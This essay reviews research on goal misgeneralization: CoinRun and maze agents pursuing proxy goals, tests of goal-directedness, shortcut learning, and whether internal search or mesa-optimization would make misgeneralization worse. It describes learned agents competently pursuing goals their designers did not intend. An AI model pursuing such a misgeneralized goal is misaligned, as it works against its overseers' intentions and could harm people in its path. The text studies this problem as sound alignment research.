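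Another approach replaces regret with learnability, which *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) defines as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate in a level. The score is highest for levels the agent solves half the time. Learnability may be good for building skill, but it looks risky as a remedy for goal misgeneralization. An agent that always goes to the corner has a success rate of zero when the cheese is elsewhere, so the level scores zero and training may drop it, even though true regret would be high there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability for this purpose, and suggest that it might still help to the extent that it leads to training on distinguishing levels.

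All these methods need a correct reward in the levels that separate the goals, but Armstrong and colleagues tried to do without one. Their proprietary algorithm, ACE, compared unlabelled images from 50 levels with moved coins against what the agent had seen in training, and produced two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right end. A person could choose between them by looking at a sample image for each. After further training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of test levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two candidates, which required no human choice, got it in 65.42 percent.

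Both figures are clearly above the standard agent's 59.13 percent, and the ACE agent also turned back for a coin that the standard agent left behind. But the team didn't report results for an agent trained with the real reward on randomly placed coins. Without that comparison, it's unclear how many of the remaining misses come from a wrong goal and how many from hard levels.

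## Deciding whether behaviour counts as goal-directed

An agent that runs past the coin and an agent that jams against a wall both earn low reward. To call either case goal misgeneralization, an experimenter has to show that the agent is pursuing a goal. Langosco and colleagues argued this for the video games from the agents' visible behaviour. They also formalized the requirement with a test that Orseau, McGill and Legg proposed in *Agents and Devices* (2018).

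### Agents and devices

The test builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people predict some things from physical laws and others from what they want. People use physics for a falling stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" wouldn't explain why it follows a parabola. An animal is easier to predict from what it wants. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

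Orseau and colleagues turned this into a calculation. A device is a fixed rule that turns inputs into outputs. An agent is a system described by the reward it pursues. An observer records a trajectory τ, the sequence of situations and actions, and asks which kind of description gave it the higher probability. The observer doesn't know which rule or which reward applies, so each kind of description is a mixture, an average over all the candidates:

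$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The priors η_agt(R) and η_dev(d) are the weights the observer gives to each reward function R and each device d before seeing anything. The term p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that a system pursuing R would produce τ, which depends on how well the observer assumes the system pursues R. In their worked example, Langosco and colleagues assume that the system takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action otherwise. They average over every ε from 0 to 1, so the observer needn't decide in advance how competent the system is.

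Their Definition 2.1 then says that a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average over the trajectories it produces in the changed environment. If it meets both conditions, Bayes' rule gives a probability for each candidate behavioral objective:

$$\eta_{\text{agt}}(R\mid\tau)\;\propto\;p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$$

### The gridworld table

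Laurent Orseau ran the test in a grid of 20 by 20 squares. Each accessible square had one candidate reward function, which gave a reward of 1 there and 0 elsewhere, and all the candidates were equally likely. Each device detected only the type of square it was facing (empty, wall, start or goal) and used a fixed table to select one of four moves, with occasional random slips.

The table gives negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, so a smaller number means a better prediction.

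| Behaviour | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Printed probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, agent goes there | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, agent goes to the old place (goal misgeneralization) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, agent moves at random (capability failure) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, agent goes to the new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

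If the observer thinks agents and devices equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent depends only on the difference between the two mixtures. For the misgeneralizing policy it is

$$p(\text{agt}\mid\tau)=\frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)+p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,14.1-30}}\approx 0.9999999$$

or odds of about eight million to one. For the capability failure, the same formula gives 1/(1 + e³), which is about 0.047 and not the printed 0.0674. Rounding can explain the gap. The entries 72 and 69 are whole numbers, so the true difference could be anything from 2 to 4, and the probability anything from about 0.12 down to 0.018. A difference of 2.63 would give the printed figure.

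The figure of 69 comes from how the team built the capability failure. They had the system move at random for up to 50 steps, unless it happened upon the one path it had memorized. Fifty moves with a one-in-four chance each give 50 × ln 4, or about 69.3. The device mixture therefore predicts this behaviour no better than guessing would, and is favoured only because the agent mixture does slightly worse. Orseau and colleagues had found much the same in 2018 for 100 random moves, where the device reading scored 141.64 and the agent reading 144.11 (lower is better). Classifying a system as a device in such cases means little more than that the observer found no goal.

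The misgeneralizing trajectories come from the same policy as those in the top row, which takes the shortest path to a fixed square. Only the designers' intended destination has changed. The scores differ, presumably because the paths differ. The mixtures can therefore distinguish goal misgeneralization from incompetence, but distinguishing it from success requires the reward.

### Limits of the test

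All the trajectories in the table came from policies that the team built by hand, not from the trained Procgen agents. The misgeneralizing policy imitates what those agents did in the cheese maze. The table therefore shows that the definition sorts clear cases correctly when the answer is already known, but not that the trained agents would meet it.

The maze agent would probably count as goal-directed, because a rule based only on the next cell would be hard to design so that it finds one particular corner in maze after maze. CoinRun is less certain. In the 2018 experiments, a system that turned whenever it faced a wall fit the device description better, scoring 20.09 as a device and 45.55 as an agent (lower is better), even though an observer might say it wanted to avoid walls. A character that keeps pressing right and jumps at obstacles could look like a device for the same reason, if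 devices are allowed to take obstacles as input. The best-known example of goal misgeneralization might then fail the formal definition of it. So might Barnett's imagined lunar lander, which follows a handful of if-then rules.

The verdict also depends on the priors. In another of the 2018 cases, a system heads for one balloon, turns round before reaching it and goes to a different one. If the observer assumes that an agent keeps one goal throughout, the system counts as a device, because the device mixture scores lower (64.49) than the agent mixture (92.14). If the prior allows an occasional change of goal, the agent score falls to 30.30 and the system counts as an agent. Langosco and colleagues left out this allowance, which their gridworld didn't need. Modelling an agent that collects keys and then turns to chests would require something like it, or a reward function that covers several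 objects.

The choice of devices has a similar effect. Orseau and colleagues also consider the most general class of devices, which includes every possible computer program and gives shorter programs more weight. One of these programs takes any reward function and works out how to pursue it. Describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most the length of that program to the description, which limits how strongly the evidence can favour the agent description. Penalising programs for their running time loosens this limit, but then almost everything may start to look like an agent, because the planning in the agent description isn't penalised. The gridworld results are clear in large part because the devices used there are simple.

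The method also doesn't scale, because the observer has to work out the best action in every situation for each candidate reward. That is manageable for about 400 squares, but Langosco and colleagues concede that the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments. They also acknowledge that useful priors over objectives are generally hard to define and that systems made of several agents don't fit the framework naturally.

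The test also depends only on behaviour, not on the internal structure that makes a system an optimizer under the 2019 theory. A table that stored the best move for every square would get the same score as a planner. Orseau and colleagues accept this consequence and give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which plays at a high level even without tree search. The network is entirely reactive, but a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is short. The shorter description treats the network as an agent whether or not it searches, so the test can't be used to find mesa-optimizers.

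### Every policy is optimal for something

A more basic objection is that every system has a behavioral objective. Hubinger and colleagues had conceded that even a bottle cap has one. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* recounts Shah's version of the objection, in which even a creature that only twitches is maximizing some utility function. If so, saying that an agent "appears to optimize a different reward" might be uninformative.

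Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone does not determine a reward function. They studied how to infer what people want from what they do, but the argument applies to any policy. They split the policy π into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of the system's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows π completely knows only that p(R) = π. Any reward function can satisfy this equation, because one possible planner outputs π whatever reward it receives.

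Some of these pairs are absurd but very simple. Let R_π be an objective like the bottle cap's, which rewards only the actions that the policy π takes. A greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, produces π when given R_π. A planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward produces π when given −R_π. A third pair combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that ignores its input and always outputs π.

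In the cheese maze, the agent goes to the corner, and at least three explanations fit its behaviour in every episode. It might want the corner and plan well, want the cheese but plan as though it were always in the corner, or want to avoid the corner but be as bad as possible at doing so. The second explanation matters most here, because it would mean that the agent has the right goal but pursues it incompetently.

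More test levels don't settle which reward an agent has. Watching an optimal agent in enough different environments can remove the ordinary ambiguity about its reward, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this needn't work when the agent's rationality is unknown. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either. Every planner-reward pair has to contain enough information to produce the agent's policy π, so none can be much simpler than π, and the absurd pairs add only a few lines to it. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward also adds almost no complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation of a human being, with all the human biases spelled out, is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. They make this claim only for "reasonable" programming languages, because simplicity depends on the language. They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions,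 assumptions about the planner or the reward that no observation could supply.

The argument seems correct, though it is somewhat less damaging for a maze agent than for a person. If the agent takes the shortest path to the corner every time, "wants the corner and plans well" is a very short description of its behaviour. The sensible reading may then be as simple as the absurd ones, rather than more complex, but that still isn't a reason to prefer it.

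### How the test answers the objection

Langosco and colleagues avoid the trivial cases by limiting what can count as a goal and as a planner. Their candidate rewards depend on which square the system occupies, which excludes R_π because it rewards actions. Their planner chooses the best actions apart from random slips, which largely rules out the agent that is perfectly bad at avoiding the corner. It also makes the agent that wants the cheese but looks in the wrong place an unlikely explanation, since moving steadily to the corner would require an improbable series of slips. These are reasonable normative assumptions, in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, but the test can't confirm them because it relies on them.

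Any behaviour fits some reward function, so finding one is not evidence that a system has goals. The comparison with devices adds a test that many systems fail: whether a short list of goals predicts the behaviour better than a set of simple rules. A twitching creature would fail it if its twitches had no relation to where it ended up.

Experimenters can also use evidence from outside the trajectory. For example, the CoinRun training runs with a few randomly placed coins make it less likely that the original agent wanted coins but couldn't recognize them. A proposal under Mikulik's note on robustness is to measure competence by training a new system on an inferred reward. This doesn't avoid the difficulty, because the reward has to be inferred first.

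According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Amin and Singh showed that experiments on behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal. To do so, the agent must see everything, maximize utility optimally and generalize perfectly to new environments, and the observer must be free to design those environments. Small games come close to meeting some of these conditions, but in an experiment on goal misgeneralization, it is uncertain whether the agent generalizes well.

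The answers seem good enough for deciding between two goals that the experimenter has named in advance, such as reaching the cheese and reaching the corner, but they are much weaker for a system whose possible goals nobody has listed.

### Measuring degrees of goal-directedness

Later work mostly replaces the choice between agent and device with a score. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, as the extent to which the hypothesis that a system is optimizing some utility function U predicts its actions better than chance. For an environment in which the system sees the full state s and chooses among |A| actions, it comes to

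$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\Big(\ln\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\ln\tfrac{1}{|A|}\Big)\Big]$$

Here π_β is a policy that favours actions with higher expected utility but is otherwise as random as possible, and β sets how strongly it favours them. Because β is chosen to best predict the agent's behaviour, a clumsy agent can still count as pursuing a goal.

Their example is a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right, with equal probability, and goes toward it 80 percent of the time. The best prediction assigns the move toward the cheese a probability of 0.8:

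$$0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2-\ln\tfrac12\approx -0.50+0.69=0.19$$

A mouse that always goes toward the cheese has an MEG score of ln 2, or 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always turns left also scores 0, because knowing where the cheese is doesn't help an observer predict its moves. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 too, because MEG measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could add a minus sign for such cases.

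The measure was tested in a small gridworld with a cliff. The score fell as the policy became more random. It also fell for an optimal policy when the goal region grew from one square to four, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying. When the algorithm instead searched for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high. The policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal covering only those squares explained it well. This small example shows that the search for a behavioral objective can return something other than the reward the designers wrote.

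MEG addresses the problem of trivial rewards by letting the observer choose which variables the utility function may depend on. If these include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. If they leave out the variables the system's goal depends on, the score can be misleadingly low. In the cheese maze, one could compute MEG for the cheese and for the corner. The two scores would be equal in training, where the cheese is in the corner, and should differ once the cheese moves. MacDermott and colleagues didn't run this comparison, but they cite the work on goal misgeneralization when they discuss distribution shift. They suggest that a true goal might keep predicting behaviour when conditions change, while a spurious one would not, and they leave the idea to future work. By that standard, the corner would be the maze agent's true goal and the cheese a spurious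 one.

Measures of this kind still mix up what a system tries to do with what it can do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing a system's performance with the best it could achieve given its abilities, c:

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c}\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

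The baseline π₀ acts at random, and the maximum is over policies with the same relevant abilities. A score of 1 means the system uses its abilities fully, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Everitt and colleagues gave language models tasks such as building the tallest possible tower from two blocks of unknown height, and estimated their abilities from their performance on the parts of each task. Most of the models, which date from early 2025 or before, scored below 1. They could estimate a block's height from noisy measurements when that was the whole task, but did much worse when it was one step in building a tower.

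This corrects for skill, as experiments on goal misgeneralization need to do. Suppose that random movement reaches the cheese in 10 percent of mazes, that the agent navigates well enough to reach it in 90 percent, and that it does reach it in 20 percent. Its score for the cheese is 10/80, or 0.125, which suggests that it isn't trying to reach the cheese, rather than that it can't. The 90 percent is hard to estimate because an experimenter can't tell a maze agent to go to a particular square, the way one can tell a language model to do one part of a task by itself. The experimenter has to infer the agent's skill from the goal it does pursue, much as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did when they scored their agents on visits to the corner. The score also can't identify that other goal unless someone thinks to measure it.

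### Whether there is a fact to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Several of their examples vary the mouse example. In one, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Random movement is then as good as any other, and whether the mouse counts as seeking the hole depends on how the problem is formalized. In another, two mice react to each other, so each one's best move depends on the other's, and the calculation soon becomes intractable.

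Their point about granularity applies more directly to the games. A mouse that goes to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and each of these goals can always be made more specific. The same difficulty arises with the CoinRun agent, which could be described as moving right, going to the wall or seeking the far edge of the level. But an experimenter can show that the agent's goal isn't the coin without knowing exactly what the goal is. The objection is therefore stronger against a complete description of what an agent wants than against a comparison between two candidate goals.

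*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) similarly argues that whether a system counts as an agent depends on prior choices, such as where to draw its boundary. In CoinRun, for example, the actor walked through the end wall, but the critic gave the highest value to standing beside it. Someone who counts only the actor as the agent will say its goal is to go right, while someone who includes the critic will report two conflicting goals. Orseau and colleagues had partly anticipated this by calling their definition of agency relative and their probabilities subjective.

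Because behavioural evidence has limits, Arghal and colleagues also examine a model's internal activations, but their behavioural tests are useful on their own. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, to move through grids to a goal square. It made more mistakes in larger and more cluttered grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping start and goal, made no statistically significant difference. An agent that had learned "go to the top right" would fail this test, so the result is good evidence that the model wasn't relying on a particular direction or corner.

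In a further test, the grid contained a key but no door for it to open. The model still reached the goal in 98.9 percent of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17 percent, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and a key lay on one of them, it took the key 67.3 percent of the time. The model plainly pursues the goal square and is also attracted to keys. A test that checks only whether the model is an agent, or which single goal best fits its behaviour, would miss this attraction.

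## Whether the results go beyond shortcut learning

An agent that passes a test of goal-directedness may still have learned only a shortcut, like an image classifier that recognizes cows by the grass around them. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin's usual position predicted the reward as well as the coin itself did, and the agent learned to use the position. Machine learning researchers already knew about failures of this kind before the CoinRun experiments. If the games only repeat those failures with a moving character, they add little evidence on the questions raised by the theory of learned optimization.

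### Shortcuts and underspecification

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures arranged the same way, but no better than guessing when position no longer indicated which shape was shown. At least three rules fit the training pictures: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). People would use shape, but nothing in the training data favours that rule over the others.

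CoinRun looks like the same problem with more moves. However, Geirhos and colleagues mention that a convolutional network couldn't have taken the star-and-moon shortcut, which depends on position. The game agents had convolutional networks and relied on position anyway. In CoinRun this isn't very surprising, because an agent can press right without knowing where anything is. In the cheese maze, the layers after the convolutional filters presumably still receive information about where in the picture a feature occurred.

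D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a closely related problem. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on new data similar to the training data. They trained the same image classifier 50 times on the same photographs, changing only the random seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9 percent on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7 percent on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

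D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the training data reward the wrong feature. For example, some skin-lesion photographs contain ink marks that doctors drew around lesions they thought were cancerous, so the most accurate model has to use the ink. A structural defect should reappear every time the model is retrained, whereas retraining an underspecified model produces models that behave differently.

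CoinRun doesn't fit neatly into either group. Its training rewards leave the goal underspecified, but the agents failed in the same way from different random starts, so a researcher who checked only for variation between retrainings would have missed the problem. The network and training algorithm apparently bias agents towards position strongly enough to produce the same result each time. Keys and Chests is a different case, because opening chests earned slightly more than just collecting keys. The most successful policy was therefore also the right one, but training stopped short of it.

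### Three agents that would run past the coin

Shortcut learning explains why an agent might follow the wrong feature, but it leaves open what the agent does with that feature. At least three kinds of agent could behave like the one in CoinRun:

- A cue follower reacts to what is on the screen or repeats a habit, such as pressing right and jumping when something is in the way. It isn't heading anywhere in particular.
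- A heuristic navigator has flexible learned rules that together bring it to a certain end state from many different situations, without comparing routes.
- A planner generates possible routes or sequences of actions and picks one that scores well on an objective represented inside it. This is the mesa-optimizer of the 2019 theory.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest explanation. They describe rats that learned to navigate a maze by the smell of the paint, although they seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, which rats see poorly. Psychologists have a rule, Morgan's Canon, against crediting an animal with a higher mental process when a lower one would explain its behaviour. Geirhos and colleagues propose the same rule for networks, with shortcut learning as the lower process.

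Applied to the games, the three descriptions lead to these predictions:

| Test | Cue follower | Heuristic navigator | Planner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved coin (CoinRun) | Keeps pressing right | Makes its way to the end of the level | Plans a way to the end of the level | Ran to the end |
| Moved cheese (Maze I) | Presses up and right, gets stuck in dead ends | Finds the corner | Finds the corner | Found the corner |
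| Some training levels with random coins | Learns to react to coins as well | Learns to end up at the coin | Learns an objective that involves the coin | Missed far fewer coins |
| Permeable end wall (CoinRun) | Walks through | Stops at the wall, unless its end state is being as far right as possible | Stops at the wall, unless its objective is being as far right as possible | Walked through every time |
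| Yellow gem against red line (Maze II) | Goes to whatever triggers its detector | Goes to the object that better fits its end state | Goes to the object that its objective ranks higher | Usually chose the gem |

The moved-coin test, the most famous of these results, doesn't distinguish between a learned reaction, a learned end state and a learned objective. Mixing in training levels with coins in unusual places doesn't either, because a new reaction, a new end state or a new objective would each lead the agent to those coins.

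The permeable wall helps a little more. A cue follower has to walk through it, whereas the other two agents do so only if they are after something further right. If we assume beforehand that a navigator is equally likely to have the wall or the far right as its end state, seeing the agent walk through should double the odds of a cue follower relative to a navigator. This is weak evidence, and repeating the test 114 times strengthens it less than 114 independent tests would, because a navigator bound for the far right would walk through every time.

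Maze I provides the best evidence against a simple cue follower. An agent that only pressed up and right would get stuck in most large mazes, but this one found the corner. Wall-following, the rule in Barnett's example, might also get an agent there, since in a maze without loops it eventually leads to every square. The follow-up study of Maze II, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, raises the possibility that agents learn a rule like this for levels in which they can't see the goal. It reports that when both objects in the maze were invisible, some agents bumped into one after 38 steps on average, while an agent moving at random needed about 96, though those mazes were tiny and had no dead ends. But a wall follower would take long detours, often run into the cheese on the way, and leave the corner again after reaching it. Comparing the agent's path lengths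 with the shortest possible ones would be a good check. Even without that, a navigator seems the better description of the maze agent, while the CoinRun agent could easily be a cue follower.

None of the results singles out the planner. Maze I has only one route between any two squares, so an agent that compares routes and an agent that has learned to recognize the right one take the same path. In the other rows of the table, the predictions for the planner and the navigator are also the same, except about what goes on inside the agent. A better behavioural test would put the agent in a situation where its learned rules are unlikely to work but planning still would, for example by closing the usual route once the agent is on its way. Success there would make planning more likely, though a richer set of rules could also explain it.

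### What the yellow gem was competing with

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced the Maze II result to the colour channel each agent had learned to use to find its goal. They also found a simpler problem with the original experiment.

They began by trying to reproduce the original experiment, and noticed that the agent often couldn't see the objects. The game shrinks each 512-by-512 picture to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it, so an object in a large maze is only a few pixels across. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking removed the line completely about half the time, but the gem only about 20 percent of the time.

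This changes what counts as chance. Suppose an agent has no preference, but always goes to the only object it can see when the other is missing. It would choose the gem in

$$\frac12+\frac{0.8-0.5}{2}=0.65$$

or 65 percent of levels, instead of half. The original 89 percent is still well above 65, so some preference for the gem probably remains. But it is a much less impressive result than it looked, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek call it relatively weak.

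They then built a cleaner version, with a fixed 5-by-5 maze, no dead ends and objects in pure screen colours. This cut a training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to about 40 minutes, which let them train over 1,000 agents. They measured skill by the average number of steps an agent took to reach an object, which was about 4 for a trained agent. An agent heading for one object stepped on another by accident about 20 percent of the time, so they treated choosing an object 80 percent of the time as a full preference.

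Most of the first 100 agents, trained to reach a yellow line, strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original. Several showed no preference but were just as skilled. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line to the gem. They had apparently switched from colour to shape without any change in their training.

The choice of colour channel explains this. An agent that learned to find the yellow line in the green channel sees a green line exactly as it saw its training goal, so it chooses the line over a gem of a different shape. An agent that learned to use the red channel can't see the green line's colour and goes to the gem. The game's background textures aren't evenly spread over the three colours, which may be why red lines fared worse than green ones. With plain black backgrounds, the results for red and green looked much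 more alike.

If this is right, an agent that prefers green lines to red ones should also prefer a yellow gem to a red line. The two preferences did go together (R² = 0.56), but less strongly than Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected, and they attribute only part of the behaviour to colour channels. One agent preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape. In another experiment, they trained 100 agents on a red line against black, where only one channel carries any information. They expected no ambiguity and had no explanation for why the agents split about evenly when offered a yellow line and a red gem.

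They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. This is underspecification much as D'Amour and colleagues describe it, except that the retrained models differ in where they go but not in skill.

These findings favour the cue-follower account, at least of how the agents pick a target. For many agents, "it goes to whatever is bright in the green channel" is a better description than the human one, "it wants yellow things". The agents still have to reach the target, but that takes little skill in a 5-by-5 maze without dead ends. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that their simplified game may not be varied enough to teach agents anything that generalizes meaningfully.

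### When shape wins

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, reached the opposite result about shape and colour. They trained agents in 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object of a certain colour and shape. Twelve agents trained on one goal, and 96 copies of them then trained on a second. Brown and Young tested every agent on pairs of objects, 276 in all, including some with colours and shapes that no agent had trained on. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, and the cross was the most influential shape.

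Their agents received larger pictures of smaller mazes, so shape was probably easier to make out than in Maze II. Whatever the reason, agents don't always prefer colour.

Brown and Young also tested whether the choices were coherent. They assumed that each agent behaves as if every object had a score, with the probability of choosing A over B given by

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}(A)-\text{score}(B))}}$$

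This assumption is demanding. If an agent chooses A over B 80 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time, it must choose A over C about 94 percent of the time, because odds of 4 to 1 in each case multiply to 16 to 1. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs. Training had not required this, since agents trained with a single object in the maze.

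An agent without an internal objective would show such orderly preferences if it found some features more attractive than others and added up the attractions. Brown and Young's own model of how the preferences develop is roughly of this kind. It tracks a few hidden variables through training, and they based it partly on theories of associative learning, which psychologists developed to explain conditioning in animals.

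One of their results resembles a well-known effect from that field. When the second goal shared a feature with the first, the agent came to value the unshared feature much less than it otherwise would have. Geirhos and colleagues describe the animal version, called blocking. Once an animal has learned that a flash of light predicts food, it sometimes fails to learn that another equally good signal also predicts food. The similarity suggests that much of what people call an agent's goals may be learned attraction to cues, though it doesn't prove that the mechanism is the same.

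### The case for a separate category

One reason to give this failure its own name, even though its cause is familiar, is that it takes more skill. A classifier that mistakes grass for a cow makes one wrong judgement, but the CoinRun agent must get past a series of monsters and gaps to reach the wrong place, and a mistake at any of them would stop it. Langosco and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning makes it possible to separate two things an agent learns, roughly how its surroundings work and what brings reward, so an agent can get the first right and the second wrong.

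Capability failures are hard to separate from objective failures in a classifier. In the discussion under Mikulik's note on robustness, one reader's example of a pure capability failure was a classifier that misreads a doctored picture of a panda. Another reader asked why this wasn't an objective failure, if the objective is to classify pandas accurately. There is no obvious answer, because classifying pandas is all the system does.

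Another answer is that a competent agent pursuing the wrong goal can do worse than an incompetent one. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order and had learned to do so by following an expert bot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that took the wrong order, the agent kept following it and collected more and more negative reward, even though it could observe that reward. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. For comparison, they turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck.

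The original games can't show that a capable agent pursuing the wrong goal can do worse than an incapable one. In CoinRun, for instance, an agent that runs past the coin and one that falls into a pit both score zero. How much worse a capable agent can do depends on how bad the states it can reach are, and these games have no states worse than failing.

The distinction also matters for fixing the problem. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of its surroundings and a separate learned model of reward. Improving the model of the surroundings would probably reduce capability failures. But if the reward model is systematically wrong, the same improvement could make the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal. One defender of the distinction under Mikulik's note similarly predicted that capability failures might go away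 as systems grow while objective failures get worse.

These are good reasons for treating the failure separately, but they concern its effects. Langosco and colleagues also say that goal misgeneralization has distinct causes, which seems harder to defend. They explain that training favours a proxy that is simpler than the real goal or comes up more often, and they cite the paper on shortcut learning for the point about simplicity. Their addition to shortcut learning is an agent skilled enough to pursue the proxy effectively.

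### A wrong goal or a missing skill

A sceptic can describe the CoinRun result without mentioning goals. On this account, the agent learned to get through levels but not to pursue coins, so it lacks a skill and its failure is an ordinary capability failure.

In 2021, the team behind the games admitted that its agents had failed to learn the general capability of pursuing the coin, but thought it more natural to say that they had a robust ability to get around and the wrong objective. Yet the 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues introduces the problem with an agent that "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere", which sounds much like a missing skill.

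The same doubt applies to the maze experiment. The agent found its way to one corner of many different mazes, but this doesn't show that it could reach any other square if that were its goal, so it may have no general ability to solve mazes.

Shah and colleagues try to settle such cases by counting a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the model is also capable of the intended goal in the new situation. They consider a model capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well would be quick compared with training a model from scratch. They define a goal as a capability that the model displays without any tuning. They call their definition of capability provisional.

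For CoinRun, the test would be to take an agent trained on ordinary levels, continue its training with coins in random places, and compare it with an agent trained on those levels from scratch. The mixed-level experiments didn't quite do this, because they varied what an agent saw from the start of training. Armstrong and colleagues did continue a trained agent's training, using a reward function for coins, and it collected noticeably more of them, but they didn't compare it with a new agent.

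The trained agent would probably learn faster than a beginner, since it already knows how to jump and avoid monsters. The sceptic could reply that this only shows it had most of the skills and needed one more. The a cutoff for learning fast enough to count as having a "wrong goal" is therefore a matter of choice. "Wrong goal" would be the more useful description if the agent needed only a few minutes of retraining, because it would correctly predict that a small change could redirect all the agent's abilities. "Missing skill" would be better if retraining took nearly as long as training a beginner. Without a measurement of retraining time, the CoinRun results support either description.

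Whether an agent lacks the right goal or the skill to pursue it matters less for the argument about danger than for classifying the failure, because the agent could harm people in its path either way.

### Whether search would make it worse

Barnett's lunar lander follows a cue by design, and steers into a red crater because its landing pads were always red. In *Malign Generalization without Internal Search*, he considers the objection that the lander has made a mistake about where the pad is, and would correct itself if it knew more. He replies that it correctly identified the red ground, but its designers didn't want it to go there. More knowledge of the terrain would therefore not help, and one can describe the lander equally well as mistaken or as having goals contrary to its designers'. One commenter objected that saying the lander has different goals is probably as anthropomorphic as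 saying it made a mistake.

Another commenter gave the example of ants, which sometimes follow each other's trails in a circle until they die. A few simple rules that usually work could produce this behavior, whether or not ants search internally, and one wouldn't guess it from the rules.

Barnett seems right that a system can do harm in this way without any internal search. The games support this conclusion to the extent that their agents are cue followers or navigators. But search might still make the harm larger or harder to contain, and the theory of learned optimization gives a reason to think it would. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer's behaviour to keep serving its own objective more reliably when conditions change, because the system works out each action from that objective. They compare plants, which mostly follow rules that evolution selected, with people, who can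 plan and so build computers, which nothing in evolution prepared them for. People can also decide not to have children, which defeats the criterion that evolution selected them by.

A lander that follows rules and one that plans would behave differently if something unfamiliar got in the way. Suppose an overhang covers part of the red crater. A lander with a rule to descend when red ground is directly below would come down on the overhang, while a planner with the same attraction to red ground could go around it. Rules can also fail separately, so a system made of them might pursue the wrong end in one situation, do something harmless in another and break down in a third. An objective that ranks every plan would steer the system toward the same end each time.

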